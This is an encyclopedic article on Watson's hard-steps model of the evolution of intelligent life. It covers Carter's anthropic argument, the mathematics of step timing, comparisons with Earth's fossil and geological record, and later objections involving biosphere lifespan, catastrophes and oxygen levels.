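# Watson's hard-steps model of the evolution of intelligent life

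## Carter's argument from the late arrival of intelligence

Watson's hard-steps model is a mathematical explanation of why intelligent life appeared so late in Earth's habitable period. Andrew Watson published it in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (2008). He argued that evolution had to pass a few very improbable steps, fewer than ten and most likely four, before observers like us could exist. If he is right, complex life is much rarer in the universe than simple cells such as bacteria, and intelligence is rarer still.

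Watson is an Earth scientist who was at the University of East Anglia when the paper came out and is now at Exeter. He is better known for his work on the oceans, and the Royal Society's profile *Professor Andrew Watson FRS* credits him with experiments that showed how much marine life depends on iron. The physicist Brandon Carter set out the core of the hard-steps model before Watson's paper, in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983).

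### Two timescales that should not agree

Carter started from a coincidence. Evolution on Earth took about four billion years to produce a scientific civilisation. The Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about ten billion years, which he took as how long it could keep the Earth habitable. The two times agree to within a factor of about two, and he saw no reason why they should. The Sun lasts as long as it does because gravity is weak, and that has no direct bearing on evolution, which is slow because living things are complicated.

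He then asked how long evolution would typically take to produce intelligent observers on a planet like ours if nothing cut it short. Biologists are far from being able to answer this. The typical time could be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, much longer, or about the same.

Carter quickly set aside the possibility that intelligence typically takes about as long to evolve as the Sun lasts, though most people would guess this from the Earth's example. The typical time could lie anywhere across many powers of ten, and only a narrow band of that range is close to the Sun's lifetime. He would reconsider this possibility only if the evidence counted against both of the others.

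If intelligence typically evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a young Earth, with nearly all of the Sun's life still to come. If it depended on a single chance event with an expected wait of 100 million years, the probability of waiting at least four billion years would be less than one in 10^17. Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why we should have arrived so much later than expected, so he rejected fast evolution. Some Earth scientists have since proposed that the delay occurred because Earth's surface took billions of years to become habitable for complex life.

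The remaining possibility is that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than the Sun's lifetime. On almost every habitable planet, the star would then give out first. Observers could find themselves only on the rare planets where intelligence evolved in time, so its appearance on Earth after four billion years is not evidence against a process that normally takes a trillion. It would be if Earth had been picked at random from all habitable planets. On most of the rare planets, evolution should have used up a good part of the available time, because there is no reason to expect them to have been much luckier than necessary.

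An observation selection effect is a bias in the evidence that arises because only places where observers evolved can be observed from within. Carter gave the example of a farmer who is losing wheat from his barn. The farmer suspects either mice or rats, sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small for rats, the catch doesn't help him tell which animal is to blame. Similarly, the existence of life on our planet is no evidence that life is common, since we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

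In *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) points out that without the selection effect, the coincidence would count against slow evolution just as heavily as against fast evolution. He also identifies a premise of the argument, that we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers. In a large enough universe, evolution runs quickly on some planets and slowly on others, and every sort of history happens somewhere. The timing of our own history therefore cannot count for or against any hypothesis unless we treat that history as a sample from those that produced observers. Carter later described his reasoning in much the same terms.

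Carter thought the result "rather strong evidence", though not watertight, that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than the Sun lasts. If so, civilisations like ours are very rare, even if planets like ours are common.

### Hard and easy steps

Carter estimated that evolution took tens of thousands of times longer to produce us than it would have if strong natural selection had favoured that outcome throughout. But selection favours only what is useful at the moment, and conditions keep changing. So he modelled the route to intelligence as a set of necessary changes, each of which depends on a lucky combination of circumstances. Each change has a fixed chance, λ, of happening per unit of time, so its expected waiting time is 1/λ.

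Whether a wait is long depends on the time available. T is the length of the habitable window, the time from when a planet can first support life until it no longer can. A necessary change is an easy step if it is almost certain to happen well within the window, and a hard step if its expected waiting time is much longer than the window. Watson calls a hard step a critical step. In a later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter compared the steps to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with only a dozen.

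Carter illustrated the idea in 1983 with eyes, wings and wheels. Eyes look easy to evolve because even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere. They evolved perhaps 40 separate times, according to Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Wings are more difficult, since a rudimentary wing is usually a burden, and only a few lineages have acquired them. Freely turning wheels seem harder still, since Carter knew of no organism that has them. But a hard step in our evolution must be necessary as well as improbable, and neither wings nor wheels were needed to produce us, so neither can be a hard step, however improbable it is.

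Easy steps hardly affect the odds, because any planet with billions of years to spare will get through them. The calculation therefore leaves them out and uses n, the number of hard steps.

### From the time left to the number of steps

The chance that a single hard step has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Because the expected wait, 1/λ, is much longer than the window, λt stays small throughout, so the chance is very nearly λt and roughly doubles when the time doubles.

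Intelligence needs all n steps, so the separate chances multiply:

$$P(t) \approx (\lambda_1 t)(\lambda_2 t)\cdots(\lambda_n t) = (\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n)\,t^n$$

If the steps have to happen in a fixed order, only one of the n! possible orders counts, so the probability of success is divided by n!. It still grows as t to the power n, so doubling the time makes success four times as likely with two steps and sixteen times as likely with four. Most successes therefore come late, and the more hard steps there are, the later they come.

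Now keep only the planets that succeed before the window closes. Among these, the fraction that had already succeeded by time t is (t/T)^n. The rates λ have cancelled out. The average arrival time follows by integration:

$$\bar{t} = \int_0^T t\,\frac{n\,t^{n-1}}{T^n}\,dt = \frac{n}{n+1}\,T$$

One hard step puts the average arrival halfway through the window, two put it at two thirds, and four at four fifths. The average time left over is T/(n+1). Dividing the time elapsed by the time remaining gives n, so a planet's inhabitants can estimate the number of hard steps behind them from

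$$n \approx \frac{\text{time elapsed}}{\text{time remaining}}$$

Bostrom illustrates the argument with a fairy tale. A princess sits behind a row of combination locks, and each suitor has one hour to open them all by trial and error or be beheaded. If the first suitor to succeed took 59 minutes, there were probably many difficult locks, and if he took 35 minutes, there were probably few. The rule gives estimates of 59 and about 1.4 difficult locks, respectively.

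Because the rates cancel, the rule gives the number of hard steps but not how hard they were. On planets where intelligence evolves, the average arrival time is the same whether the steps have expected waits of a hundred billion years or a hundred trillion, although the chance that intelligence evolves differs enormously. Carter remarked that a single step with an expected wait of ten billion times the Sun's lifetime would be enough to make our civilisation unique in the galaxy. He saw nothing implausible in such a figure, but the lateness of our arrival cannot be used to test it.

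### Why Carter allowed only one or two

The Sun is about halfway through its life, with about five billion habitable years still to come. The elapsed and remaining times are therefore roughly equal, and the rule gives a value near one. Carter concluded that one or two hard steps fitted well, and that three or more quickly became difficult to reconcile with so long a future.

The answer surprised him because he had expected n to be very large. The fossil record looks to him like steady progress, with some important novelty, such as the placenta, every hundred million years or so. If each of these had been a hard step, n would be several tens. But of all the planets that complete thirty hard steps in time, only about one in a billion does so in the first half of its window.

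Carter saw two ways to resolve this. He preferred to accept the low number and suppose that only one or two changes had been hard, perhaps the origin of the genetic code and the last advance in brain development. The placenta and most other milestones would then be improbable but unnecessary. He noted that civilisation might just as well have arisen among egg-laying animals. The alternative was that Earth stops being habitable long before the Sun runs out of fuel. He called this ad hoc but could not rule it out, because the ice ages had shown that the climate responds to influences nobody fully understood.

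### The window shortens

Climate modelling has since made the ad hoc alternative the more likely of the two. The Sun brightens as it ages, and is already 25% brighter than when the solar system formed, according to *Hello?* (West 2008), an account of Watson's model for general readers. Extra warmth speeds up the weathering of silicate rocks, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air. Over the very long run, plants may starve for lack of carbon dioxide, or the Earth's surface may become too hot.

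Using an early model, Lovelock and Whitfield estimated that the biosphere would end in only 100 million years, when carbon dioxide would fall below the 150 parts per million that most plants need. Caldeira and Kasting (1992), in *The life span of the biosphere revisited*, used a better treatment of the greenhouse effect and included C4 plants, such as maize, which can live on less than 10 parts per million. They estimated that the biosphere would last at least another 0.9 billion years if carbon dioxide set the limit, and 1.5 billion if heat did. The Earth might lose its water to space within a further billion years. In some later models, including the one by Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, complex life lasts longer, but Carter and Watson both used a figure of about one billion years.

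In 2007 Carter took the window to be about six billion years long, with five billion gone and one billion left. Dividing the time elapsed by the time remaining gives five hard steps. He allowed anything from four to eight and leaned towards six, partly because of the dates of major changes in the fossil record. Watson divided the roughly four billion years since life began by the same remaining billion, which gave his best guess of four. The two figures differ largely because Carter and Watson start counting at different times. Every estimate that Mills and colleagues found in the literature after 1983 is above two. However, Carter said he would return to two steps if the Earth had at least two billion years left.

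The rule gives only a rough estimate. For a given n, the relative probability of arriving at exactly the observed point in the window is n(t/T)^(n−1). This equals 1 for a single hard step, and the table compares other numbers of steps with that value.

| Hard steps (n) | Average arrival, as a share of the window | Relative probability if half the window has gone | Relative probability if four fifths has gone |
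|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.75 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.50 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 86% | 0.19 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.02 | 1.34 |

Under Carter's original assumption of a long future, one and two steps fit the date of our arrival equally well and better than any other number, while ten steps are nearly ruled out. If only a fifth of the window is left, four steps fit best, but only twice as well as a single step, and ten are still quite plausible. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes, for a model in which life and intelligence arise by separate random processes, that our position near the end of the window is only weak evidence that intelligence is slow to develop. The date of our arrival alone cannot determine the number of steps more precisely. The earlier steps also have dates, and Watson's own contribution was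 to work out when each of them should have happened.

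## Watson's calculation and its match with Earth's history

Watson extended Carter's model to give a probability distribution for the date of each hard step. He found that the steps should tend to be evenly spaced through a planet's history, and he compared this prediction with rough dates from rocks and fossils for the most likely candidates for hard steps on Earth.

### The date of each step

Watson kept Carter's constant rates and assumed that the hard steps must happen in a fixed order. He said in the Space.com article *Intelligence* that the model was "deliberately simplified enough that the math can be solved analytically".

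West sets out the start of the derivation. Suppose that the first step happens at time s and the second at a later time t. Both expected waits are much longer than the window, so neither step is noticeably more likely at one time than at another. The probability density for the pair of dates is therefore λ₁λ₂, whatever the dates are. Adding up every possible date for the first step gives the density for the second step alone:

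$$\int_0^t \lambda_1\lambda_2\,ds = \lambda_1\lambda_2\,t$$

A third step adds another integration and another power of t. In general, the density for the m-th step is proportional to t^(m−1).

Most planets that get as far as step m never complete the rest. To keep only those that do, we multiply by the chance that the other n − m steps fit into the remaining time, T − t. By the same law that governs our own arrival, this chance is proportional to (T − t)^(n−m). Scaling the result so that the total probability is one gives

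$$f_{m,n}(t)=\frac{n!}{(n-m)!\,(m-1)!}\cdot\frac{t^{m-1}\,(T-t)^{n-m}}{T^{n}}$$

*On the origin and evolution of life in the Galaxy* (McCabe and Lucas, 2010) omits the exponent on T in this formula, but the paper's calculated curves have the correct form.

The formula also describes something simpler. Throw n points at random onto a line of length T and number them from left to right, and the m-th point will have exactly this distribution. The points cut the line into n + 1 intervals, all with the same average length, so the average date of the m-th step is

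$$\bar{t}_m=\frac{m}{n+1}\,T$$

The last interval is the time left after observers appear. On average, it is as long as the wait between one hard step and the next.

Watson's window opened four billion years ago, roughly when a heavy bombardment by asteroids ended, and lasts five billion years. His four hard steps are then expected one, two, three and four billion years after the window opened, and the last of these dates matches our own arrival. With ten hard steps, only about 11% of the planets that ever produce observers would have done so by this point in the window.

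### Why the hardest steps take no longer than the others

Equal spacing was known before 2008. Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life*, credit it to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, an essay on why we see no civilisations elsewhere in space, explained it with an example about picking locks.

Someone has one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock takes ten times as long on average as the one before. The attempt nearly always fails, but the table shows how the hour divides up when it succeeds.

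| Lock | Usual average time | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | – | 14 minutes |

When all the locks open within the hour, the two easy locks take about as long as usual. The two hard locks take the same time as each other on average, although one is ten times harder. A lock that usually takes ten hours is almost equally likely to open in any minute of the hour, and so is one that usually takes a hundred. Replacing the first with the second makes success ten times rarer but does not change when the lock opens in successful attempts. We therefore cannot infer how hard a hard step was from the time it took on Earth.

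This result does not depend entirely on each step having a constant chance. In *New Hard Steps Results* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that the statistician David Aldous extended it to histories with many branching paths, and to steps whose chance grows in proportion to the time already spent waiting. In the second case the hard steps still take equal times on average, but the time left over is only half as long as a step. If four billion years have passed and one billion remain, this would imply two hard steps instead of four. Equal spacing is therefore more robust than the number of steps Watson derived from the timing of our arrival.

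### How even the spacing should be

The intervals are equal only on average. With n steps, the standard deviation of an interval is √(n/(n+2)) times its mean, or about 82% of the mean for four steps. On planets that complete all four steps in Watson's window, the four waits and the time left over average one billion years each, but the longest averages 2.3 billion years and the shortest 0.2 billion. Any two of them differ by a factor of at least two about two thirds of the time.

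Hanson's derivation also implies that, provided the steps are in the right order, the model gives every set of dates the same probability density. A perfectly regular history is therefore no more likely than any particular irregular one. A roughly even record on Earth is compatible with the model but is not strong evidence for it, and an uneven record counts against the model only if many steps fall within a small part of the window.

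### Seven transitions, or five

For candidates, Watson turned to the major transitions, which are changes in how living things store and pass on information. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight of them in 1995. Watson used seven, leaving out the move from solitary individuals to colonies:

1. Replicating molecules came together in compartments, or protocells.
2. Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
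3. DNA and the genetic code appeared, and with them prokaryotes, the simple cells that include bacteria.
4. Eukaryotes appeared, which are complex cells with a nucleus.
5. Sexual reproduction began.
6. Cells became specialised, which led to animals, plants and fungi.
7. Humans developed language.

Seven hard steps in a window of five billion years should be about 625 million years apart, so the third should come after nearly 1.9 billion years. But McCabe and Lucas date the third step, the appearance of prokaryotes, to only half a billion years after the window opened, so three of the seven steps fall in its first tenth.

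Watson found that the model fitted much better if the origin of prokaryotes counted as a single hard step, which leaves five hard steps in all. Perhaps one of the early changes was hard and the others were easy. This is reasonable within the model, since a change that happened quickly is more likely to have been easy. However, the dates are the reason for merging the steps, so the better fit is not independent support for the model.

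McCabe and Lucas checked Watson's comparison using slightly different dates. For each transition, they calculated the probability that the step would have happened by its estimated date. A value near 50% means the step happened about when expected, a low value means it came early, and a high value means it came late. With seven steps, the probabilities were 25, 10, 3, 33, 23, 11 and 21%. All seven steps came early, and the third, the origin of prokaryotes, had the lowest probability. With the first three steps merged into one, the probabilities were 41, 70, 50, 27 and 33%.

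They then scored each version by its average distance from 50%, so a lower score means a closer fit. They started with humans alone, added earlier transitions one at a time, and got the best score with five steps.

McCabe and Lucas also considered keeping all seven steps and opening the window earlier. Opening it at the birth of the Solar System, 4.6 billion years ago, did not improve the fit enough. The seven steps fitted well only if the window opened about six billion years ago, before the Sun existed. In that case, life would have begun around another star and travelled to Earth.

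### Four steps fit better still

Watson's best guess was four steps rather than five. The University of East Anglia's press release, *Is there anybody out there?* (2008), says that they probably include single-celled bacteria, complex cells, specialised cells, and intelligent life with language. This list omits sexual reproduction, and there is a biological case for doing so. Lingam and Loeb cite evidence that the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes already reproduced sexually, so complex cells and sex may have arisen together.

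McCabe and Lucas did not score Watson's four steps together. They worked backwards from humans, so their four-step version included sex and left out prokaryotes. Their dates for Watson's steps are 0.5, 2.1, 2.8 and 4.0 billion years, against expected dates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion. The probabilities are about 34, 56, 41 and 41%, which differ from 50% by an average of 10 percentage points. The average for their best version is 14 points, so their finding that five steps fit best depends on which transitions they included.

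Lingam and Loeb tried other lists of hard steps. They argued that Earth may have been habitable from about 4.5 billion years ago, since the bombardment may have been milder than people thought, or life may have survived it. This gives a habitable window of 5.5 billion years, with humans appearing after 4.5 billion and 1 billion remaining. Dividing the time elapsed by the time remaining gives 4.5 hard steps, and they settled on five.

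Their first list of five replaced sex with the origin of plastids, the compartments in which plant and algal cells carry out photosynthesis. For a second list, they looked for important events about 0.9 billion years apart, the spacing expected for five steps. They dropped plastids and added the much earlier origin of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis. They also tried six steps, based on a list by Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach that includes the spread of life onto land.

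The table shows scores for all these versions on McCabe and Lucas's measure. The first three rows use their dates and a five-billion-year window. The other rows use Lingam and Loeb's dates and window.

| Hard steps | Probability of each step by its estimated date (%) | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Seven major transitions | 25, 10, 3, 33, 23, 11, 21 | 32 |
| Five, with the first three merged | 41, 70, 50, 27, 33 | 14 |
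| Four, also leaving out sex | 34, 56, 41, 41 | 10 |
| Five, with plastids instead of sex | 54, 80, 58, 47, 37 | 12 |
| Five, with oxygen-releasing photosynthesis | 54, 53, 48, 47, 37 | 5 |
| Six, including life on land | 61, 34, 64, 23, 48, 30 | 15 |

Lingam and Loeb's second list has by far the best score, but they chose the list for its even spacing. The score also depends on the uncertain date when oxygen-releasing photosynthesis originated. Estimates range from 3.8 to 1.9 billion years ago, and Lingam and Loeb used 2.7 billion. Using 3.8 billion would lower the probability for that step from 53% to about 12%, and using 1.9 billion would raise it to about 78%.

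The measure is also questionable. If the model were true, each probability would be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the average score across successful planets would be 25, however many steps there were. A score of 5 indicates far more regularity than the model predicts. Scores of 10, 14 and 15 do little to distinguish four steps from five or six, and even the 32 for seven steps is not far from what the model predicts. The best evidence against seven steps is the 3% probability for prokaryotes.

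### Oxygen and the geological eons

Watson also looked for hard steps in the history of Earth's biogeochemical cycles, the exchanges of carbon, oxygen and other elements among life, air, water and rock. These cycles have undergone a few major reorganisations, and Watson suggested that two of these reorganisations might mark hard steps. One came at the boundary between the Archean and Proterozoic eons, about 2.5 billion years ago, and the other between the Proterozoic and the Phanerozoic, about 540 million years ago.

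Oxygen rose around both times. Lingam and Loeb put the first rise, to about 1% of today's level, between 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago. The second, to nearly modern levels, came perhaps 550 million years ago, though its date is much less certain. Watson told Space.com that some hard steps may have changed the biosphere irreversibly. For example, once photosynthesis had added oxygen to the air, every later step had to happen in its presence.

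The eon boundaries fall about 1.5 and 3.5 billion years into Watson's window. If the origin of life and our own arrival are the other two hard steps, the expected dates are two and three billion years, each with a standard deviation of one billion, so both boundaries fall well within one standard deviation of their expected dates.

But a geological boundary may not show when the hard step happened. Hanson points out that oxygen could not build up until it had reacted with the iron dissolved in the oceans, and that eukaryotes could not have been widespread before then. Any hard step that led to them may have happened much earlier, in populations too small to leave fossils.

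### Carter's five or six, and Hanson's seven to nine

In 2007, Carter used the fossil record to support his preference for six steps. The first was the origin of life. He took the next four from the palaeontologist William Schopf: photosynthesising bacteria about 3.5 billion years ago, eukaryotes by 1.8 billion and perhaps as early as 2.5 billion, sex about 1.2 billion, and large animals about 0.6 billion. The sixth was the emergence of humans. The gaps between the dated steps range from 0.6 to 1.3 billion years and average about 0.8 billion, close to the billion years that Earth may have left.

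Carter's second argument for six hard steps was based on Earth's four eons. He argued that their lengths are too unequal for each to represent one step. The Archean and Proterozoic are each roughly twice as long as the other two, so he assigned them two steps each and the others one each. This is a weak reason for rejecting four steps, since two intervals in a history with four hard steps usually differ by a factor of two or more.

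Carter's choice between five and six hard steps depends on where life began. Life seems to have appeared on Earth soon after conditions allowed it, which suggests that its origin was easy if it began there. Carter would then drop that step and Earth's earliest eon, leaving five hard steps that begin with photosynthesising bacteria. These differ from McCabe and Lucas's five, which include the origin of prokaryotes. The physicist Paul Davies, however, had argued that life may have started on Mars, where conditions were favourable earlier, and reached Earth on meteorites. That would allow enough time for the origin of life to be a hard step too, making six.

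Hanson estimated a higher number of hard steps, seven to nine, from much the same record. He allowed for several within a single gap between fossils and added the amniotic egg, which let vertebrates breed on dry land. He put the steps typically about 0.3 billion years apart and predicted that the window would close in about another 0.3 billion years. In Caldeira and Kasting's climate model, the biosphere lasts at least three times that long from now. This makes Hanson's count less likely but doesn't rule it out, because with eight hard steps in Lingam and Loeb's window, about a fifth of successful planets would still have a billion years or more left.

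## Objections to the model's assumptions

Published estimates range from one hard step to nine, partly because the date of our arrival constrains the number only loosely. If four fifths of the Earth's habitable period has passed, five steps fit that date exactly as well as four, and twelve fit about as well as one. The Earth scientist David Waltham found that models with up to twelve steps fit within a 95% confidence interval, as Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) note in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. Watson's estimate of four is in the middle of the published range, and it depends on how much longer the Earth can support complex life.

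### A longer future

The usual estimate that plants will survive another billion years comes from climate models in which rocks weather much faster as the Earth warms, removing carbon dioxide until plants run out. Graham and colleagues repeated the calculation using recent data that suggest weathering responds less to temperature. They also included the carbon dioxide that roots release into the soil, which speeds up weathering. As plants decline, weathering therefore slows, and carbon dioxide in the air falls more slowly and for a while rises. In their model, land plants survive until heat kills them, 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now.

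Graham and colleagues start the habitable window 4.4 billion years ago, when water was already flowing on Earth's surface. Dividing the time elapsed by the time remaining then gives 2.4 to 2.8, so they suggest two or three hard steps. This lowers the best estimate but does not rule out four. If 1.86 billion years remain, the observed timing is most likely with three steps and 94% as likely with four.

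The estimate of a longer future is uncertain. Graham and colleagues assume plants can survive up to 65°C, which one grass tolerates with the help of a virus-infected fungus in its roots. Using the 50°C limit of earlier models can bring extinction forward by a few hundred million years. One recent study also supports the older view of weathering, and if that view is right, plants could still starve before they overheat.

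An early start for life strengthens the case for an easy origin more if there were two hard steps than if there were five, because two hard steps in a window this long should come about two billion years apart. But the evidence allows life to have begun anywhere from almost immediately to 800 million years after the Earth became habitable. Graham and colleagues calculate that a hard first step would be surprisingly early, at the usual 5% level, only if it happened within about 80 million years of the Earth becoming habitable.

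### Steps that catastrophes can undo

In Watson's model, life never loses a step it has completed. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) added catastrophes that send life back to an earlier stage. In one version, intelligence needed six hard steps, each with an expected wait a thousand times as long as the habitable window. Catastrophes could undo the first two steps, but once life had completed the third, catastrophes could no longer set it back.

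When catastrophes were frequent, the first three steps came almost together on the planets that produced intelligence. The other three were spread evenly over the rest of the window. To see why, suppose that catastrophes strike at a rate μ, which is much higher than the rate of any step. The first step happens at rate λ₁. The second must then happen before the next catastrophe, and the chance of that is about λ₂/μ. The third faces the same race, with a chance of about λ₃/μ. The three steps together therefore happen at a rate of about

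$$\lambda_1\cdot\frac{\lambda_2}{\mu}\cdot\frac{\lambda_3}{\mu}$$

This rate is constant and extremely low, so the cluster behaves like one very hard step. Dividing the time elapsed by the time remaining would give an estimate of four hard steps when there were six.

Watson merged the three earliest major transitions into one hard step because they happened close together. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall point out that each could have been a hard step if early life could not withstand catastrophes until it had completed all three.

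Catastrophes may also threaten complex life more often than simple life, since many disasters that would wipe out large-brained animals would spare simpler organisms. In that case, the later hard steps on successful planets come closer and closer together. The past 550 million years brought a burst of new animal groups, land plants, land vertebrates, larger brains and language. The original model allows only one or two hard steps in so short a time, but with catastrophes there could have been more.

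Evolutionary dead ends have a similar effect. For example, life might have settled on a genetic code that formed more easily but limited later complexity. On planets that avoided this, the better code had to appear quickly.

These changes make the model harder to test, because a cluster of steps no longer counts against it. They also require catastrophes frequent and severe enough to undo a step across the whole planet, and there is little direct evidence that this happened to early life.

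Catastrophes might explain our late arrival without any hard steps. The astronomer Milan Ćirković and others have suggested that events such as gamma-ray bursts held intelligence back until such events became rarer. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall tested this with five easy steps, each taking about a tenth of the window on average. Without catastrophes, 97% of planets would produce intelligence in time. Catastrophes delayed the steps they could undo, but the others still happened early. Catastrophes alone therefore explain Earth's record poorly, because complex cells took well over a billion years to appear even though gamma-ray bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water.

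### How long the waits might have been

Carter and Watson assumed that the waits were longer than the window and estimated the number of steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose the steps and estimated how long each would typically take. Their fullest version had four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. They set the start of the window at 4.2 billion years ago and dated the first three steps to 3.8, 1.8 and 1.2 billion years ago. They dated intelligence to about the present, with one billion years left in the window.

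They used a Bayesian method, starting with a probability for every possible wait and revising it in light of the dates. They knew too little to guess even the order of magnitude, so they gave every power of ten the same starting probability. The waits ranged from a few minutes, about as fast as bacteria can divide, to ten billion billion years. They allowed for the selection effect by comparing the dates only with histories in which intelligence evolved before the window closed.

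Short typical waits fit the dates badly, because a delay of two billion years would be extremely unlikely if complex cells typically took 100 million years to evolve. But the dates of hard steps hardly depend on how hard the steps are, so the dates can't be used to set an upper limit on the typical waits.

Before taking the dates into account, the analysis gave an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of completing the four steps. Taking them into account lowered that probability to 0.03%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that the expected waits probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many powers of ten.

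How far the expected waits for the steps exceed Earth's lifetime depends on the starting assumptions. In a version with three steps, the waits had to be assumed to be no longer than 40 billion years to leave even a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than one in ten chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this limit is unrealistically low, because a step that needs a particular combination of many parts could take almost any length of time. The evidence against very short waits is much stronger, provided that the chance of each step stayed constant over time.

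The result also depends on whether we accept the self-indication assumption, the view that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Accepting it makes short waits much more probable, because they would produce many more observers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not adopt it, partly because it would also favour almost any bizarre theory that implies a large enough population.

### Steps that only look improbable

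If a step were found to have happened twice independently, that would rule out extremely long waits for it. Supporters of hard steps therefore look for evolutionary singularities, traits or events that appear to have arisen only once. Mills and colleagues examined the five candidates most often listed in eight earlier sources: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. They argue that all five may have been probable, and that an event could look unique for three reasons other than being improbable.

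A step that seems to have happened only once may also have happened in other lineages that then died out. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that many groups with a recently evolved, repeated innovation contain five species or fewer, so they could easily disappear. One example is *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors acquired photosynthetic compartments about 100 million years ago, independently of plants and algae. Biologists know of only three such species. If they had lived and died a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned that this step happened twice. By one estimate, life itself could have started ten or more times, with only one lineage surviving.

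The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler argued that traits built from many genes rarely vanish without leaving traces in later generations. This makes it less likely that a surviving lineage has lost such a trait without our noticing, but an extinct lineage has no descendants to carry the traces.

Second, the first lineage to make a step may have prevented others from following. Watson himself had considered this in *Revolutions That Made the Earth* (2011), where he and Timothy Lenton suggested that the first cyanobacteria, which evolved oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, may have suppressed potential rivals by "out-competing them before they had time to get the biochemistry right". Humans may similarly have driven other intelligent relatives, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction.

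Third, a successful lineage may change its environment so much that the step cannot happen again. Life probably began when the air had no oxygen. Photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air, which would prevent a new origin of life but not the survival of existing life.

These possibilities weaken the inference that a step was improbable because it happened only once, but they do not show that any of the steps was easy. If the first lineage to complete a step always excludes rivals, for example, the step will appear to have happened only once whether it typically takes a million years or a trillion. Mills and colleagues say that they have proposed an alternative to the hard-steps model, not disproved it.

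They also call it a "category error" to use the major transitions as a list of hard steps, as Watson did in 2008. Biologists now usually define a major transition as the joining of formerly independent organisms into a new kind of individual. Neither human language nor oxygen-releasing photosynthesis fits this definition. Some transitions that do fit, such as the evolution of naked mole-rat colonies, had nothing to do with our origins. This is a good reason to distrust Watson's list, but the model's mathematics does not depend on the list.

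### Waiting for oxygen

If the steps were easy, something else must have delayed them. Mills and colleagues suggest that each could happen only after the environment became suitable, and their main example is oxygen. The table shows how much oxygen the later steps needed and when the air contained enough.

| Step | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air had enough |
|---|---|---|
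| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
| Animals | 0.1–1% | Disputed: perhaps well before animals appeared, perhaps only shortly before |
| Humans | 53–59% | Reliably from about 0.4 billion years ago |
| Open fires, and industry based on them | About 88% | Around the same time as for humans |

On these figures, the air has been suitable for humans for only the last 9% of Earth's history. We would then have arrived late because the Earth became habitable for us late, a kind of delay Carter had found hard to imagine.

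A lack of oxygen cannot have delayed the first two candidate steps. Life may not have been able to begin until oceans formed or asteroid impacts became less severe. Cyanobacteria may have needed cooler seas, since their modern relatives cannot grow above about 73°C, but many climate models suggest the early oceans were already cool enough.

Even for the later steps, oxygen does not explain the whole delay. The oldest fossils of complex cells, about 1.65 billion years old, date from more than 500 million years after oxygen reached the necessary level. Humans appeared about 400 million years after the air became suitable. Mills and colleagues expect that other conditions, such as nutrients and temperature, also mattered.

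The alternative proposed by Mills and colleagues also requires the environmental changes to have been likely. In some models, oxygen was bound to rise once photosynthesis began. If its rise was improbable, Mills and colleagues accept that the hard steps would be geological instead of biological.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen argument. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared about 340 million years ago. Short waits became more probable under these assumptions, because both steps seemed to have happened fairly quickly once they were possible. But the dates still could not exclude extremely long waits. Low oxygen can explain why a step did not happen sooner, but this does not show that the step was likely.

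### Hanson's reply

Hanson responded to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias. He granted that any particular step might have waited for suitable conditions, but objected that this does not explain why the gaps between the steps are roughly equal, or why they are roughly as long as the time the Earth has left. Both patterns are expected if there were hard steps, and he wrote that the second would otherwise be "a remarkable coincidence".

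Mills and colleagues calculate that the gaps between the five candidate steps average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion depending on how they date complex cells. The hard-steps model predicts a standard deviation of about 0.7 billion years for gaps of this average length, and at most about one successful planet in six would have four gaps as even as these. The evenness is therefore weak support for hard steps, and a series of fixed delays could produce it just as well.

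The choice of candidates weakens the support further. The five steps are the same as in Lingam and Loeb's second list, which they chose to fit a spacing based on the time the Earth has left. The match with the time remaining therefore results partly from how the list was chosen. The gaps in Hanson's own earlier list were too short to match.

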